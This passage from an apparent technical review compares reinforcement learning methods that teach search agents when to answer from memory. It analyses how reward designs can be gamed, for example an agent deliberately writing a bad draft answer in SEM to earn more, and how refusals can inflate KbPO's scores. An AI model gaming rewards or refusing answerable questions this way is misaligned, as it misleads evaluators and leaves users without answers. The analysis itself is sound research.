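More than a third of the accuracy gain comes from Bamboogle, a benchmark so small that its 4.8-point rise in EM represents only six more correct answers. Without Bamboogle, the average gain is 1.36 points. Weighting the benchmarks by size gives a gain of 1.42 points on multi-hop questions and 0.93 on single-fact questions. Chen and colleagues also chose which training checkpoint to report for the baselines by their scores on the test benchmarks, which makes small differences harder to trust. When they added AKBE to three other reinforcement learning algorithms, multi-hop EM rose by only 0.36 to 0.55 points, though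 the number of searches fell each time.

Much of AKBE's reduction in searches comes from stopping sooner rather than from using memory. A version with only the tool-dependent examples, which all come from questions the model can't answer without searching, cut the average number of searches on multi-hop questions from 3.16 to 2.85, over half of the full method's reduction.

The results for Qwen2.5-7B support the same conclusion. On multi-hop benchmarks, AKBE cut searches per question from 3.77 to 2.94 and raised EM by 2.1 points. On single-fact benchmarks, it averaged 1.00 searches per question, against 1.05 for Search-R1. The agent presumably searched once on almost every question, as three of the four IKEA agents did, although the instruction-tuned version of the same model can answer more than half of TriviaQA without searching. AKBE's measurements of the model's knowledge therefore seem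 to have done little to reduce searching on the questions where skipping it should have been easiest.

An average training step took 15% less time than with GRPO alone, even with eight more rollouts per question. Rollouts without search are quick, and the others grew shorter as the agent learned to search less.

### How the categories shifted

Chen and colleagues compared the mix of categories in the first 40 steps of training with that in steps 201 to 240, using the 7B model on multi-hop questions. The share of questions that the model got wrong both with search and from memory fell by 5.8 percentage points. The efficiency category, where both succeed, grew by 4.2 points, more than any other. The hallucination category, where only memory succeeds, shrank. Chen and colleagues take the growth of the efficiency category as a sign that the model was internalising knowledge.

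Part of that growth may not come from better memory. A question moves from hallucination to efficiency when the agent gets better at searching, even if its recall hasn't changed. The share of questions the model could answer from memory is the sum of these two categories, so if hallucination shrank by *h* points, that share rose by 4.2 − *h*. Because the four shares add up to 100%, the tool-dependent category must have grown by 1.6 + *h*. Efficiency grew the most, so 1.6 + *h* can't exceed 4.2, and *h* is at most 2.6. The share answerable from memory therefore rose by roughly 1.6 to 4.2 points.

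This shift is real but much smaller than the 11.6 points Tang and colleagues observed. The two groups used different questions, models and definitions of a correct set of attempts, so a gap is not surprising. Another possible reason is that AKBE doesn't apply reinforcement learning to the attempts without search and only imitates some of the successful ones. Yang and colleagues found that training a model to imitate its own correct answers improved recall less than reinforcement learning did. On NQ, this imitation raised Qwen2.5-7B from 21.4% to 27.0%, less than half the gain from reinforcement learning.

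### Penalty or imitation

When the agent searches exactly once in every rollout where search is available, SAAS's penalty, like IKEA's reward, does not teach the agent that it could have skipped the search. AKBE can, because it uses a rollout from the attempts without search as an example, even if the agent never skips the search when it has the option.

AKBE also provides a training signal when searching misleads the agent. If every rollout with search is wrong and a few from memory are right, AKBE trains the model to imitate one of the correct ones. SAAS would label such a question as needing no search, but its search penalty applies only to correct answers, so wrong answers that followed a search receive no extra penalty.

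In practice, though, it was SAAS that got agents to skip searches. Its 7B agent averaged 0.56 searches per question on TriviaQA and 0.74 on NQ, both single-fact benchmarks. Its penalty has a strong effect whenever all the answers in a group are correct, while AKBE always gives its examples a low weight. The stronger effect also seems to have lowered accuracy. On versions of Qwen3-4B, SAAS lost 0.8 points of accuracy with 43% fewer searches, and AKBE gained 1.85 points with 18% fewer. Tang and colleagues scored answers with a judge and Chen and colleagues used exact match, so these figures give only a rough idea of the trade-off.

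### Neither group counts under-search

Both groups measure efficiency in ways that detect only over-search. Tang and colleagues report the number of searches, the share of answerable questions on which the agent searched anyway, and the share of searches that were redundant. An agent that never searched would score perfectly on all three. Chen and colleagues report tool productivity, the number of correct answers divided by the number of searches. On multi-hop questions with Qwen3-4B, OTC has higher productivity than AKBE, but its accuracy is 5.6 points lower. In both papers, under-search appears only as lost accuracy, which gains from other parts of the training can hide.

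The SAAS results allow a rough estimate, for one benchmark, of how often the agent answered from memory when it couldn't do so reliably. On NQ, the 3B agent averaged 0.72 searches per question, so it answered at least 28% of the questions without searching. It skipped the search on 53.8% of the questions it could answer unaided. The untrained model could answer 21.6% of NQ unaided, so if training didn't change what the model could recall, those skipped searches account for about 12% of all questions. That leaves at least 16% of all questions that the agent answered from memory but couldn't answer reliably. Even if training doubled the share it could recall, the minimum would be about 5%. The agent also lost more accuracy on NQ than on any other benchmark, scoring 2.8 points below the agent trained on outcomes.

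Qi and colleagues track under-search during training. At each step, they ask the model whether it can answer confidently and compare the probabilities it gives to "yes" and "no". They count under-search when "no" is more likely but the agent answers instead of searching. After about 100 steps, the rate was mostly lower with their method than with a standard step-by-step training method. But the measure relies on the model's own belief, so it misses cases where the agent should have searched but was confident in a wrong answer.

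## KbPO: judging the search results as well as the model's memory

An agent's best choice depends on both what it remembers and what the search engine returns. *Trust Within?* (Feng, Jiang et al., 2026) uses a method called KbPO (Knowledge boundary Policy Optimization) to train agents to consider both. A KbPO agent should ignore poor search results if it knows the answer. If it doesn't know the answer and the search finds nothing useful, it should refuse to answer.

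### Four cases

The table shows the behaviour that KbPO rewards in each case, with the examples that Feng and colleagues give.

| | Search results are useful | Search results are not useful |
|---|---|---|
| **Memory suffices** | Combine both: who is the chief executive behind Starship? | Trust memory: who wrote the Harry Potter novels? |
| **Memory is wrong or missing** | Rely on the results: which band released the 2008 album *Fleet Foxes*? | Refuse: who was the cinematographer of the 1998 Estonian short film *Kallis härra Q*? |

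In the Starship example, the model remembers Elon Musk, and the search returns a page that names him as the founder of SpaceX. In the Harry Potter example, the search returns an article about the character, and the agent should still answer J.K. Rowling. *Fleet Foxes* is a weak example of missing knowledge because the album has the same name as the band, so the agent could guess the answer from the question.

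KbPO's cases depend on how good the search results are, so they mainly concern what an agent should do after searching, while IKEA and the other methods mainly concern whether to search at all.

*Divide-Then-Align* (Sun, Xie and colleagues, 2025) had already used the same four cases for models that receive passages without searching for them. For Llama-3-8B on NQ, only the passages were enough for 52% of questions, only memory for 3%, either one for 12% and neither for 32%. On a score that counts correct answers and justified refusals, a Llama-2-7B model reached 64.1% when its training labels were based on both sources, 58.9% when they were based on the passages alone and 45.8% on memory alone. This supports considering both, though the passages mattered much more.

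When search fails, strong models don't reliably distinguish questions they can answer from memory from those they can't. Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026), in *Search Engines Never Say No*, removed the supporting passages for 557 questions and had the search tool report that it had found nothing reliable. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 answered 39% of the questions correctly from memory, so they would have lost many correct answers by refusing every time. But they admitted not knowing on only 3%, and most of the remaining answers were wrong or hedged.

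### Two measures of what the model knows

Feng and colleagues build their training questions from HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA. Over several rounds, they make each question harder by adding another fact for the agent to find or by replacing a precise detail with a vague one. The model, with its weights frozen, then answers each question N times without search (N = 5), and they calculate two measures.

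The first is the solve rate, μ. A question counts as known if μ is at least 0.6, or three correct answers out of five. The second is semantic stability, σ, the average similarity between the answers:

σ = 2 / (N(N − 1)) × Σ cos(e_i, e_j), summed over all pairs with i < j

Here e_i is the embedding of answer *i* (a list of numbers that represents the answer's meaning), and cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical answers. The table shows four hypothetical questions, assuming that any two different answers have a similarity of 0.5.

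| Five answers without search | Solve rate | Stability | Use in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| The correct answer five times | 1.0 | 1.00 | Known; likely to be kept |
| The correct answer three times, two different wrong ones | 0.6 | 0.65 | Known; likely to be dropped |
| Five different wrong answers | 0 | 0.50 | Unknown; likely to be kept |
| The same wrong answer five times | 0 | 1.00 | Unknown; likely to be dropped |

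Feng and colleagues use stability only to select clear training cases, not to decide whether a question counts as known. They prefer the most stable known questions and the least stable unknown ones, because training on similar questions near the boundary between known and unknown could teach the agent contradictory behavior.

This selection tends to remove questions on which the model repeats the same false answer. An agent is especially likely to rely on its memory wrongly for these questions, so training on them would help. The solve rate would correctly label them as unknown because it uses the reference answer. After training, the agent has no reference answer and may be unable to distinguish a false answer it gives consistently from one it knows.

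Larger models don't make fewer of these errors. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, sampled 15 answers per question from models of various sizes. Questions on which a model always gave the same wrong answer were about as common or slightly more common with larger models, while other errors were much rarer. A method that checks whether answers agree detected these repeated errors about as well as chance.

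Reasoning may make the problem worse. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) compared the same Qwen3 models with reasoning on and off. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to agree when reasoning was on. The questions were mostly about mathematics and science, so the effect on recalled facts may differ.

### The reward

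KbPO trains with GRPO on five rollouts per question. The outcome score is word-overlap F1, as in SAAS. Small additional rewards encourage the correct format, such as a valid search request. The alignment reward then compares the agent's behaviour with the one its case prescribes:

R_align = +α if they match; otherwise −α

The appendix sets α to 1 but also lists rewards that differ by case.

| Case | Rewarded behaviour | Bonus | Listed penalty |
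|---|---|---|---|
| Memory and search both useful | Combine them | +1.0 | −0.5 for ignoring the results |
| Only search useful | Rely on the results | +1.0 | −0.5 for ignoring the results |
| Only memory useful | Trust memory | +0.2 | None |
| Neither useful | Refuse | +0.5 | −1.0 for answering |

When neither the search results nor the model's memory is useful, the incentive to guess depends on the weight of the alignment reward, which the paper leaves unclear. If the reward counts in full, a refusal earns 0.5, a wrong answer −1 and a lucky guess 1 − 1 = 0 (ignoring the small format rewards), so refusing is always better. If it has the weight of 0.2 that applies to format rewards, a refusal earns 0.1, a wrong answer −0.2 and a lucky guess 0.8, so guessing earns more on average whenever it succeeds more than 30% of the time. BAPO, from Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), instead rewards "I don't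 know" only when no attempt in the group is correct.

The reward may also encourage needless searches. On a question the model knows, an agent that combines memory with useful search results earns 1 for the answer and 1 for the behaviour. The evaluation prompt assigns a quality of 0 to an empty set of results, so an agent that answers without searching would apparently get only the memory-only reward of 1.2. A valid search request also earns a small format reward, and no part of the reward penalizes extra searches.

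### What depends on the judge

After searching, the agent writes a summary. Another language model, the judge, reads the question, the retrieved passages and the summary. It scores the passages from 0 to 1 and decides whether the agent combined its sources, relied on the passages, relied on memory or refused. The passage score and the solve rate determine which behaviour earns the bonus, so the judge's errors can make KbPO reward the wrong behaviour.

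The threshold for useful results seems too low. The judge's instructions assign 0.5 to passages with partial information that is "insufficient" for an answer, but KbPO treats any score of at least 0.5 as useful. An agent that doesn't know the answer and finds such passages is therefore supposed to rely on them, and it may lose 0.5 in reward for refusing to answer.

The judge also works without the reference answer. It can recognise irrelevant passages, but it could give full marks to a false passage that appears to answer the question. The judge's category for answers from memory explicitly includes hallucinations, so a made-up answer can earn the memory bonus if the model usually gets the question right.

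In one example of trusting memory, the agent was asked which film had the younger director, *Vadakakku Oru Hridayam* or *The $1,000,000 Reward*. The search returned a page about a medical award. The agent correctly chose the first film without naming either director or giving an age. Feng and colleagues attribute this to internal knowledge, but the agent could have guessed, as with AKBE's two-option questions. Random guessing between two options gets at least three of five answers right half the time, and three is enough for KbPO to label the question as known.

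The quality of the results depends partly on the agent's query. In another example, the agent had to name the child of the director of the 1988 film *Evidence*. It searched for the whole question at once, got a page about a musician called Evidence, and answered "I don't know". Feng and colleagues consider this an appropriate refusal, but the agent was allowed a second search and could have looked for the director first. An agent could earn a refusal bonus after searching badly, although it would earn more by finding the right answer.

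Feng and colleagues compared the judgements of GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen2.5-72B on 35,583 training samples. The correlation between each pair of models was above 0.87 for both tasks, and the final version combines all three. This makes the reward less dependent on any one model, but without a comparison with human judgements it doesn't show that the models' judgements are right. Chandradevan and colleagues tested a different judge that filters out unsuitable passages. With it, the search tool reported failure on 61% to 71% of questions whose evidence was missing, but also on 28% to 36% of those whose evidence was available.

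### Every refusal counts as a success

Feng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models of three sizes and tested them on nine benchmarks, using a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. Their main table gives a failure rate, so lower is better:

failure rate = 100 − (F1 + refusal rate)

F1 here is the word-overlap score. The table below gives averages over the nine benchmarks for KbPO, two agents trained on outcomes, and the untrained model.

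| Model | Untrained, no search | ReSearch | Search-R1 | KbPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 86.0% | 76.4% | 85.3% | 70.7% |
| 3B | 83.8% | 75.0% | 72.2% | 64.3% |
| 7B | 79.7% | 76.3% | 69.3% | 58.0% |

KbPO has the lowest average failure rate at every model size, but it doesn't do best on every test. On PopQA, its 7B agent failed on 67.8% of questions, compared with 63.7% for ReAct, which prompts a model to alternate between reasoning and searching without further training.

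The table's caption describes the refusals as correct, but the calculation includes all refusals. Feng and colleagues also report F1 and refusals separately for the 3B agent, and adding the two reproduces every score in the main table. An agent that refused every question would have a failure rate of zero.

Separating the two parts changes how the 3B results look. Here a higher total is better, because it is 100 minus the failure rate.

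| Benchmark | KbPO: F1 | KbPO: refusals | KbPO: total | Search-R1: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 44.0 | 16.1 | 60.1 | 55.1 |
| NQ | 21.6 | 9.9 | 31.5 | 34.7 |
| PopQA | 19.1 | 7.8 | 26.9 | 34.2 |
| HotpotQA | 29.0 | 13.4 | 42.4 | 37.2 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 26.7 | 2.8 | 29.5 | 29.9 |
| Bamboogle | 23.1 | 8.8 | 31.9 | 29.9 |
| MuSiQue | 13.0 | 25.6 | 38.6 | 13.5 |
| FRAMES | 12.3 | 25.1 | 37.4 | 10.8 |
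| GAIA | 5.3 | 17.5 | 22.8 | 4.7 |
| Average | 21.6 | 14.1 | 35.7 | 27.8 |

Search-R1's total probably comes almost entirely from F1. Chandradevan and colleagues found that a 7B Search-R1 agent refused fewer than 1% of questions even when the evidence was missing. *EchoSpec* (2026) reports that it refused 3% to 14% of such questions, down from 47% before training. If Search-R1 also rarely refused here, KbPO's answers were about six points less accurate on average, and its lead came entirely from refusals.

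If Search-R1 had refused questions at random, as often on each benchmark as KbPO did, its average failure rate would have fallen from 72.2% to about 61.5%, which is lower than KbPO's 64.3%. The main results therefore don't show that KbPO has learned when to refuse.

### Ablations and agreement with the four cases

The alignment reward seems to improve the agent's answers. On five benchmarks, the full 3B agent averaged an F1 of 28.1, compared with 20.8 without the alignment reward and 19.0 without the format rewards. But Search-R1 averaged 38.2 on the same benchmarks, so the alignment reward may have improved a rather weak baseline.

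Feng and colleagues also report that balancing the rewards for refusing and for trusting memory cut errors from 94.9% to 64.0% on TriviaQA and from 99.1% to 86.1% on NQ. They don't define these error rates precisely or specify the unbalanced rewards. The untrained model's failure rate on TriviaQA without search was only 61.2%, so training with the unbalanced rewards had probably failed badly, perhaps because the model learned to refuse almost everything.

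Feng and colleagues conclude that KbPO aligns the agent's behaviour with the four cases, but they don't report how often the agent did what its case prescribed or how often it searched. Their main evidence is that it refused more on harder benchmarks, including 45% of questions on XBench, where its F1 was zero. Across all ten benchmarks, F1 and refusal rate have a correlation of about −0.62, which weakens to −0.38 without XBench. The agent also refused 16.1% of questions on TriviaQA, its best benchmark, but only 2.8% on 2WikiMultiHopQA, where its F1 was much lower. Counting refusals on questions the agent could have answered would be a useful test. Sun, Xie and colleagues did this for their own method, and about 38% of one model's refusals were on questions it could have answered from memory or the passages.

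### KbSD: learning from a copy that gets hints

Feng, Jiang and Wu (2026) argue in *KbSD* that a reward or penalty at the end of a rollout gives an agent too little guidance on how to reach the right decision. Their successor to KbPO adds self-distillation, in which a model learns from a better-informed copy of itself. The copy, or teacher, receives a hint containing the solve rate, the stability, the quality of the search results and the behaviour prescribed for that case. The model being trained, or student, receives only the question and learns to match the teacher's reasoning token by token.

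The training loss differs by case:

- When both sources are useful, the student writes an attempt and training discourages tokens that the teacher considers unlikely. This concentrates the student on the teacher's preferred way of combining the sources.
- When neither is useful, the student imitates attempts written by the teacher. This preserves the variety of ways to explain that the evidence is insufficient.
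- When only one is useful, training mixes the two losses and adjusts their weights so that an update tends to reduce both.

KbSD keeps KbPO's rewards and adds a penalty for refusing a question that memory or search could answer. The teacher's hint can reveal that the search results are poor before the teacher has examined them. A student that copies the resulting refusal might learn to give up without checking the evidence properly.

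On the same measure, KbSD reduced the average failure rate from 64.3% to 47.6% on the 3B model and from 58.0% to 41.2% on the 7B model. Feng, Jiang and Wu don't report F1 and refusals separately, so it's unclear how much more accurate the answers became. On GAIA, a set of difficult tasks for AI assistants, the 7B agent's F1 and refusals add up to 58.3, compared with 10.1 for Search-R1. Most of the 58.3 is probably refusals, which may be sensible when the agent can search only an old copy of Wikipedia. But the researchers describe refusals on 2WikiMultiHopQA and PopQA as low, and if that is right, F1 must have risen a lot on those benchmarks.

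The ablations suggest that most of the improvement comes from learning from the teacher's attempts. Over five benchmarks, the 3B agent's failure rate was 46.5% with the full method, 49.1% when it always imitated the teacher's attempts, and 64.3% when training used only the student's attempts. The version without distillation averaged 61.9%, but its five scores are identical to KbPO's, so it appears to be KbPO itself. KbPO also lacks the new refusal penalty, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of that penalty from that of distillation.

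KbSD can still over-search. One question mentioned a ship of the Royal Australian Navy and asked which organisation the submarine HMAS *AE1* belonged to. The question already contained the answer, but the agent searched ten times before giving it, despite a stated limit of two. Feng, Jiang and Wu acknowledge that this problem remains. The rollout still received an outcome reward of 2.00, and the reward, like KbPO's, has no penalty for extra searches.

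## How the methods decide that a model knows an answer

AKBE and AdaSearch both compare a model's sampled answers with a reference answer, but they differ in how many must be correct for the question to count as known. If a model answers a question correctly in about three attempts out of ten, AKBE will almost certainly classify the question as known, while AdaSearch will usually classify it as unknown.

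Two other methods use evidence from a single rollout. *SEM* (Sha, Cui and Wang, 2025) has the agent write a draft answer before it decides whether to search. β-GRPO, proposed in *Search Wisely*, uses the probabilities the model assigns to the words of its own search queries.

| Method | Test | Model tested | What the result decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Searcher++ | Did a correct rollout make no searches? | Current model | Which correct rollouts get the bonus |
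| IKEA | At least 1 of N answers correct | 3B model before training | The mix of training questions |
| AKBE | At least 1 of 8 correct | Current model | Which rollout the model imitates |
| SAAS | At least 2 of 4 correct | Current model | Which searches cost reward |
| AdaSearch | At least half of K correct | Model after stage 1 | Which verdict earns the reward |
| KbPO | At least 3 of 5 correct, stable answers preferred | Frozen model | Which behaviour earns the bonus |
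| SEM | Draft answer close enough to the reference | Current model | Whether stopping or searching can earn a reward |
| β-GRPO | Every token of the search queries likely enough | Current model | Whether a correct answer after a search counts |

A wrong label matters most in SEM and AdaSearch, where it can reduce a full reward to zero. It matters much less in IKEA, which uses the label only to balance the training questions (Huang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025, *Reinforced Internal-External Knowledge Synergistic Reasoning for Efficient Adaptive Search Agent*).

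### A draft answer

SEM's agent reasons, writes a draft answer, and then either stops or searches and writes a second answer. The reward uses the word-overlap F1 score and a threshold, τ:

- If the draft scores at least τ and the agent stops, it earns the draft's F1.
- If the draft scores below τ and the agent searches, it earns the second answer's F1.
- In every other case, including a broken format, it earns 0.

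An agent that searches after a good draft therefore receives no reward, even if its final answer is right. SAAS would subtract only 0.05 for the same search.

The agent has to decide whether to search without knowing whether its draft answer is right. Suppose the draft is right with probability *p*, and a search leads to the right answer with probability *q* whether or not the draft was right. The average reward is *p* for stopping and (1 − *p*)*q* for searching, because a search is rewarded only when the draft was wrong. Stopping is better whenever *p* is greater than *q*/(1 + *q*), which is about 47% if searches succeed 90% of the time.

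The formula also lets an agent search without risking the penalty, and earn the full *q*, by deliberately writing a bad draft. If its memory is right 60% of the time, stopping earns 0.6, searching after an honest draft earns 0.36, and searching after a deliberately bad draft earns 0.9. Sha and colleagues don't report how accurate the drafts were, so it is unclear whether their agents learned to do this.

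The Qwen2.5 models were trained on a balanced mix of multi-hop questions from MuSiQue and multiple-choice exam questions from MMLU. The model was assumed to be mostly unable to answer the MuSiQue questions from memory and mostly able to answer the MMLU questions. The agents were also tested on HotpotQA and on GSM8K, a set of maths word problems.

| Test | 7B: EM | 7B: searched on | 14B: EM | 14B: searched on |
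|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | 15.6% | 97.4% | 20.6% | 97.1% |
| HotpotQA | 35.8% | 97.5% | 40.4% | 98.8% |
| MMLU | 70.9% | 1.8% | 75.6% | 0.1% |
| GSM8K | 71.8% | 14.6% | 79.4% | 0.8% |

Sha and colleagues take these search rates as evidence that the agent can tell when it needs outside information. But an agent could produce nearly the same rates just by telling exam and maths questions from questions about people and places. When Tang and colleagues tested an untrained Qwen2.5-7B, it answered 28.3% of HotpotQA questions correctly without search. The 7B SEM agent skipped the search on only 2.5% of HotpotQA questions. If the agent could recall as much as the untrained model, it searched on at least nine in ten of the questions it could already answer.

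The comparisons with other agents are not very informative. ReSearch, which was trained on outcomes, became unstable on this mix of questions. Its 7B version almost never searched, while its 14B version searched on every HotpotQA question and 55% of the maths problems. A 14B model with a search engine but no such training did about as well on HotpotQA as SEM, scoring 59.6% to 58.4% when another model judged the answers.

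### A confident query

β-GRPO does not test the model's memory. It finds the least probable token in a rollout's search queries, including the markers around them, and takes that probability as the agent's confidence in its searches. A rollout that searches earns 1 if its answer is correct and this probability is above 0.4, and 0 otherwise. A rollout that doesn't search needs only a correct answer.

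The idea came from a test of four Search-R1 agents on four sets of multi-hop questions. Each agent produced five responses per question, and *Search Wisely* compared the responses with the most confident queries to those with the least confident queries. Those with the most confident queries were more accurate in 10 of the 16 comparisons and tied in the other 6.

A low probability may mean that the agent doubts whether to search, or that the query could be worded in many ways. An agent can avoid the second problem by copying the question. In one example, the trained agent was asked which country Sul America Esporte Clube is in. It searched for the question word for word, with a confidence of 0.99, and answered Brazil. An agent trained with the ordinary reward reasoned without searching that the club was probably Brazilian, but failed to give a definite answer.

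Training from scratch with this reward did not teach a model to search effectively, so the experiment started from a 3B Search-R1 agent. Further training brought average EM to 34.4% with β-GRPO and 30.9% with the ordinary reward. The share of searches for answers the model could have given from memory fell only from 21.1% to 19.9%, while the error rate in steps without a search fell from 42.0% to 34.7%.

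Chen and colleagues found a similar pattern when they ran β-GRPO on Qwen3-4B. On multi-hop questions, the trained model was one point more accurate than Search-R1 and made 5% fewer searches, but on single-fact questions the average number of searches rose from 1.41 to 1.53. Rewarding confident queries seems to improve how an agent searches more than it teaches the agent when to rely on memory.

### What ten samples can show

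Most of the other methods count correct answers, and what "know" means depends on how many they require. If a model's chance of answering correctly is *p*, the chance of at least one correct answer in ten independent samples is 1 − (1 − *p*)^10. For a model that is right 10% of the time, that is 65%. The table gives the chance that a question passes each rule.

| Model is right | At least once in ten | At least twice in ten | At least half of ten |
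|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of the time | 65% | 26% | 0.2% |
| 30% of the time | 97% | 85% | 15% |
| 50% of the time | 99.9% | 99% | 62% |
| 70% of the time | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 95% |

Under the "at least once" rule, a model knows an answer if it can produce that answer at all. This is reasonable for finding facts that training might make easier to recall, but it is a poor guide to whether an agent should skip a search, because the agent gives only one answer. The "at least twice" rule excludes a single lucky guess but still treats as known many questions that the model usually gets wrong. The "at least half" rule is closest to the ordinary meaning of knowing an answer, which is that the model will probably be right if asked.

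Suppose a model is right 90% of the time on 20 of 100 questions, 30% of the time on another 30, and 10% of the time on the remaining 50. Suppose also that an agent learns the labels perfectly and answers from memory whenever the label is "known".

| Rule, with ten samples | Questions labelled known | Accuracy from memory on them |
|---|---|---|
| At least once | 82 | 37% |
| At least twice | 59 | 46% |
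| At least half | 25 | 79% |

An agent could therefore follow its labels exactly and still be wrong most of the time when it answers from memory.

A test's strictness depends on the number of samples as well as the number of correct answers required. SAAS requires two correct answers out of four, which is much stricter than two out of ten. Its test is much closer in strictness to KbPO's than to AKBE's. A question that the model gets right 30% of the time has a 94% chance of passing AKBE's test, 35% for SAAS's and 16% for KbPO's. To have an even chance of passing, a question must be one that the model gets right about 8% of the time for AKBE's test, 39% for SAAS's and 50% for KbPO's.

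R1-Searcher++ tests the model's memory only through the rollouts that happen to skip the search, so the number of samples varies. If two of its 16 rollouts skip the search on a question the model answers correctly from memory 30% of the time, there is a 51% chance that at least one of the two is correct.

None of these counts compares the model's accuracy from memory with its accuracy when it searches. If only accuracy matters, an agent should answer from memory only when its memory is more likely to be right than a search. AKBE and SAAS both collect the rollouts needed for this comparison but do not make it. If one of eight attempts from memory is correct and all 16 with search are correct, AKBE still trains the model to imitate the correct one from memory. SAAS starts penalising searches when two of four attempts from memory are correct, even if all four attempts with search are correct.

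### Five hard cases

A model can pass by guessing on yes-or-no questions and on AKBE's choices between two names. Stricter thresholds help with random guessing, but a model may also give the same answer every time. If it always says "yes", it passes or fails every rule depending only on whether the reference answer is "yes". More samples and KbPO's stability measure don't help with this bias. A better test would check the facts behind the answer, such as the two dates of death when the question is who died first.

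Facts that change are a problem for every method here, because all of them treat the benchmark's reference answer as correct. A benchmark built in 2018 would give Theresa May as the British prime minister. A model that remembers only May would pass every test of knowledge and learn not to search, although an agent should look up questions like this. If the model remembered a later prime minister instead, it would fail, learn to search, and find the outdated answer in the 2018 copy of Wikipedia that most of these experiments use. Song and colleagues tell their agent to search when its knowledge may be out of date, but they still reward it for recalling the old answer.

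A wrong answer that the model gives confidently causes less trouble during training, because checking it against the reference answer reveals the error. Some methods correct the error more strongly than others. AdaSearch rewards the model for saying that it doesn't know, and AKBE gives it a successful search to imitate if there is one. SAAS only avoids penalising the searches that the question needs, so the correction has to come from the ordinary reward for a right answer.

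A correct answer can fail the test if its wording differs from the reference answer. If the reference is "New York City" and the model answers "New York", AKBE counts the answer as wrong because it requires an exact match. AdaSearch uses a looser test for its labels to avoid penalising small differences in format, but it also rejects "New York" because it accepts only answers that contain the whole reference. SEM uses a word-overlap score, which would be 0.8 here and may or may not reach the threshold.

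SEM's results suggest how common such mismatches can be. Its 7B agent scored 35.8% on HotpotQA by exact match and 61.7% according to a judge, so exact match rejected about four in ten of the answers that the judge accepted. The gap is probably smaller for agents trained on exact match, because they learn the style of the reference answers. But searching can also correct the wording of an answer, since the retrieved passages may contain the exact phrase. AKBE could then label a question as needing search even though the model already knew the fact and lacked only the usual name for it.

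When a model knows only part of what a question requires, as with who was president in the year Citibank was founded, the right label is "unknown", but that label doesn't show which part to look up. R1-Searcher++, SAAS and AKBE partly solve this by comparing search counts across rollouts, so a rollout that looks up only the founding year can set the standard for the others. AdaSearch, KbPO and SEM don't compare search counts.

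Testing each step separately addresses the problem more directly. *Search Wisely* asked models to answer each of their own search queries from memory, given the reasoning so far. Search-R1 could have answered 27.7% of its queries this way, and R1-Searcher 20.2%. The analysis also found errors in 34% of the steps where Search-R1 did not search and 63% of the steps where R1-Searcher did not. β-GRPO does not use these results in its reward, but HiPRAG, a later method from some of the same researchers, rewards agents for each step.

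### Fixed labels and on-policy labels

Three groups compared labels fixed at one point with on-policy labels. Two found that on-policy labels worked better, and one found the opposite.

| Method and model | Source of the labels | Accuracy | Searches per question | Decision F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAAS, Qwen2.5-3B | Current model | 45.8% | 1.13 | – |
| SAAS, Qwen2.5-3B | Model before training | 42.8% | 1.07 | – |
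| AKBE, Qwen3-4B, multi-hop | Current model | 46.82% | 2.60 | – |
| AKBE, Qwen3-4B, multi-hop | An already trained agent | 45.84% | 2.45 | – |
| AdaSearch, Qwen2.5-3B | Model after stage 1 | 36.0% | 1.08 | 54.0 |
| AdaSearch, Qwen2.5-3B | Current model | 35.2% | – | 51.3 |

Tang and colleagues argue that labels from the untrained model go out of date as it improves, which is plausible but doesn't explain why searches fell. The untrained model could answer fewer questions from memory, so its labels should have marked fewer questions as known, triggered fewer penalties and led to more searches. Searches may have fallen because the fixed labels also fixed the number of searches each question was supposed to need. If the untrained model reached an answer with a single lucky search, SAAS would penalise every search after the first on that question for the rest of training.

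AKBE's fixed labels had the opposite problem because they came from an agent that had finished training. Chen and colleagues suggest that they overestimated what the model knew early in training and discouraged searches it still needed. The multi-hop results fit this explanation, but on single-fact questions the version with fixed labels searched slightly more (1.22 times per question compared with 1.16) and was 0.8 points less accurate. That version also imitated rollouts written by another agent, so the timing of the labels was not the only difference.

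AdaSearch's on-policy version changed even more. It trained the model to answer from memory, answer with search and judge its own knowledge at once, instead of leaving the judgement to a second stage. Its scores may therefore be lower because these tasks are hard to learn together. On Llama-3.2-3B too, decision F1 fell from 60.6 to 58.6 and EM from 39.0% to 37.7%.

The three results are compatible if what matters is whether a label fits the model when training uses it, regardless of how often the label is measured. SAAS's fixed labels came from a model too early in training, and AKBE's came from one too late. AdaSearch measures its labels after the model has learned to answer from memory and just before it learns to judge its knowledge. Lin and colleagues found that stage 2 did not reduce the model's ability to answer from memory, so the labels probably stayed accurate. In the version that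 relabels at every step, the same verdict could earn a reward early in training but not later, as the model's recall improved.

Some of the differences are small enough to be due to chance. When Lin and colleagues tested the same trained AdaSearch agent three times with random sampling, its average EM had a standard deviation of 0.5 points, which doesn't include variation between training runs. The gaps of about one point for AKBE and AdaSearch are therefore weak evidence. SAAS's three-point gap is larger, but changing its threshold by one correct answer lowered accuracy by two to three points.

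SAAS would allow a cleaner test because its search penalties begin only in its second stage. Tang and colleagues could fix the labels at the start of that stage instead of before training. If accuracy stayed near 45.8%, that would support the timing explanation, and later training could skip the repeated measurements.

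## Whether the rewards teach calibration or overconfident answers from memory

Suppose an agent's memory gives the right answer to a question with probability *p*, and one search leads to the right answer with probability *q*. The agent's search decisions are well calibrated if it skips the search only when *p* is high. But under most of the rewards, the best choice depends on how *p* compares with *q*, so the agent can earn more by answering from memory even when that answer is probably wrong.

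### When answering from memory earns more

Naive Shaping deducts 0.05 per search from the reward for a correct answer. Answering from memory earns *p* on average and searching once earns 0.95*q*, so memory earns more when

p > 0.95q

With the bonus of 0.2 that Lin and colleagues used for IKEA, answering from memory earns 1.2*p* on average and searching once earns 1.133q + 0.05(1 − q), so memory earns more when

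1.2p > 1.083q + 0.05

The table gives the value of *p* above which answering from memory earns a higher reward than searching. AdaSearch rewards the verdict "yes" whenever the model's solve rate is at least one half, so its threshold does not depend on *q*.

| Reward | Searches succeed 90% of the time | 50% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Shaping | 86% | 48% | 19% |
| IKEA, bonus 0.2 | 85% | 49% | 22% |
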